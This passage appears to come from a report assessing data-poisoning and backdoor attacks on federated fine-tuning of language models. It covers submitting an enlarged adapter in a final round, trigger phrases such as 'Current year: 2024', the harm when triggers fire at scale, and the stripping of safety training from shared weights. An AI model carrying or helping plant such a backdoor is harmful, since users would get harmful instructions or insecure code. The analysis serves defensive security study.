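The effect of a single submission therefore has to be inferred from smaller networks. If a server averages adapters without limiting their size, one enlarged adapter should be able to replace the shared one, as happened with the image classifier and word predictor of 2018. The slow start in Biswas and colleagues' experiment suggests that one submission would achieve little in a system that limits the length of updates, as Covenant's did. However, fine-tuning runs are often short. If a bad adapter were submitted in the last of 24 rounds, there would be no further honest training before people used the model.

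The harm from a successful attack depends largely on the trigger. A meaningless word such as "BadMagic" affects hardly anyone until the attacker uses it. Chen and colleagues tested some triggers that were closer to ordinary language, such as "Current year: 2024". If a model receives ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 contains the trigger, a thousand requests a day get the attacker's answer. A refusal would be a nuisance, but a harmful instruction in a medical answer or a security hole in generated code would be far more serious. Souly and colleagues caution, however, that more complex behaviour might take more poisoned data.

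Removing the safety training of a shared model affects everyone who uses it. The attack adds less danger if the weights are public, because a determined person can already fine-tune a private copy to stop refusing. It matters more when a company hosts the model, because users cannot change the weights. But a hosted model is easier to repair, since the operator can replace it for everyone at once. Lidin and colleagues published Covenant's final weights and intermediate versions for download. If someone later found a backdoor in them, the developers could issue a corrected model, but they could not recall copies people had already built into other products.
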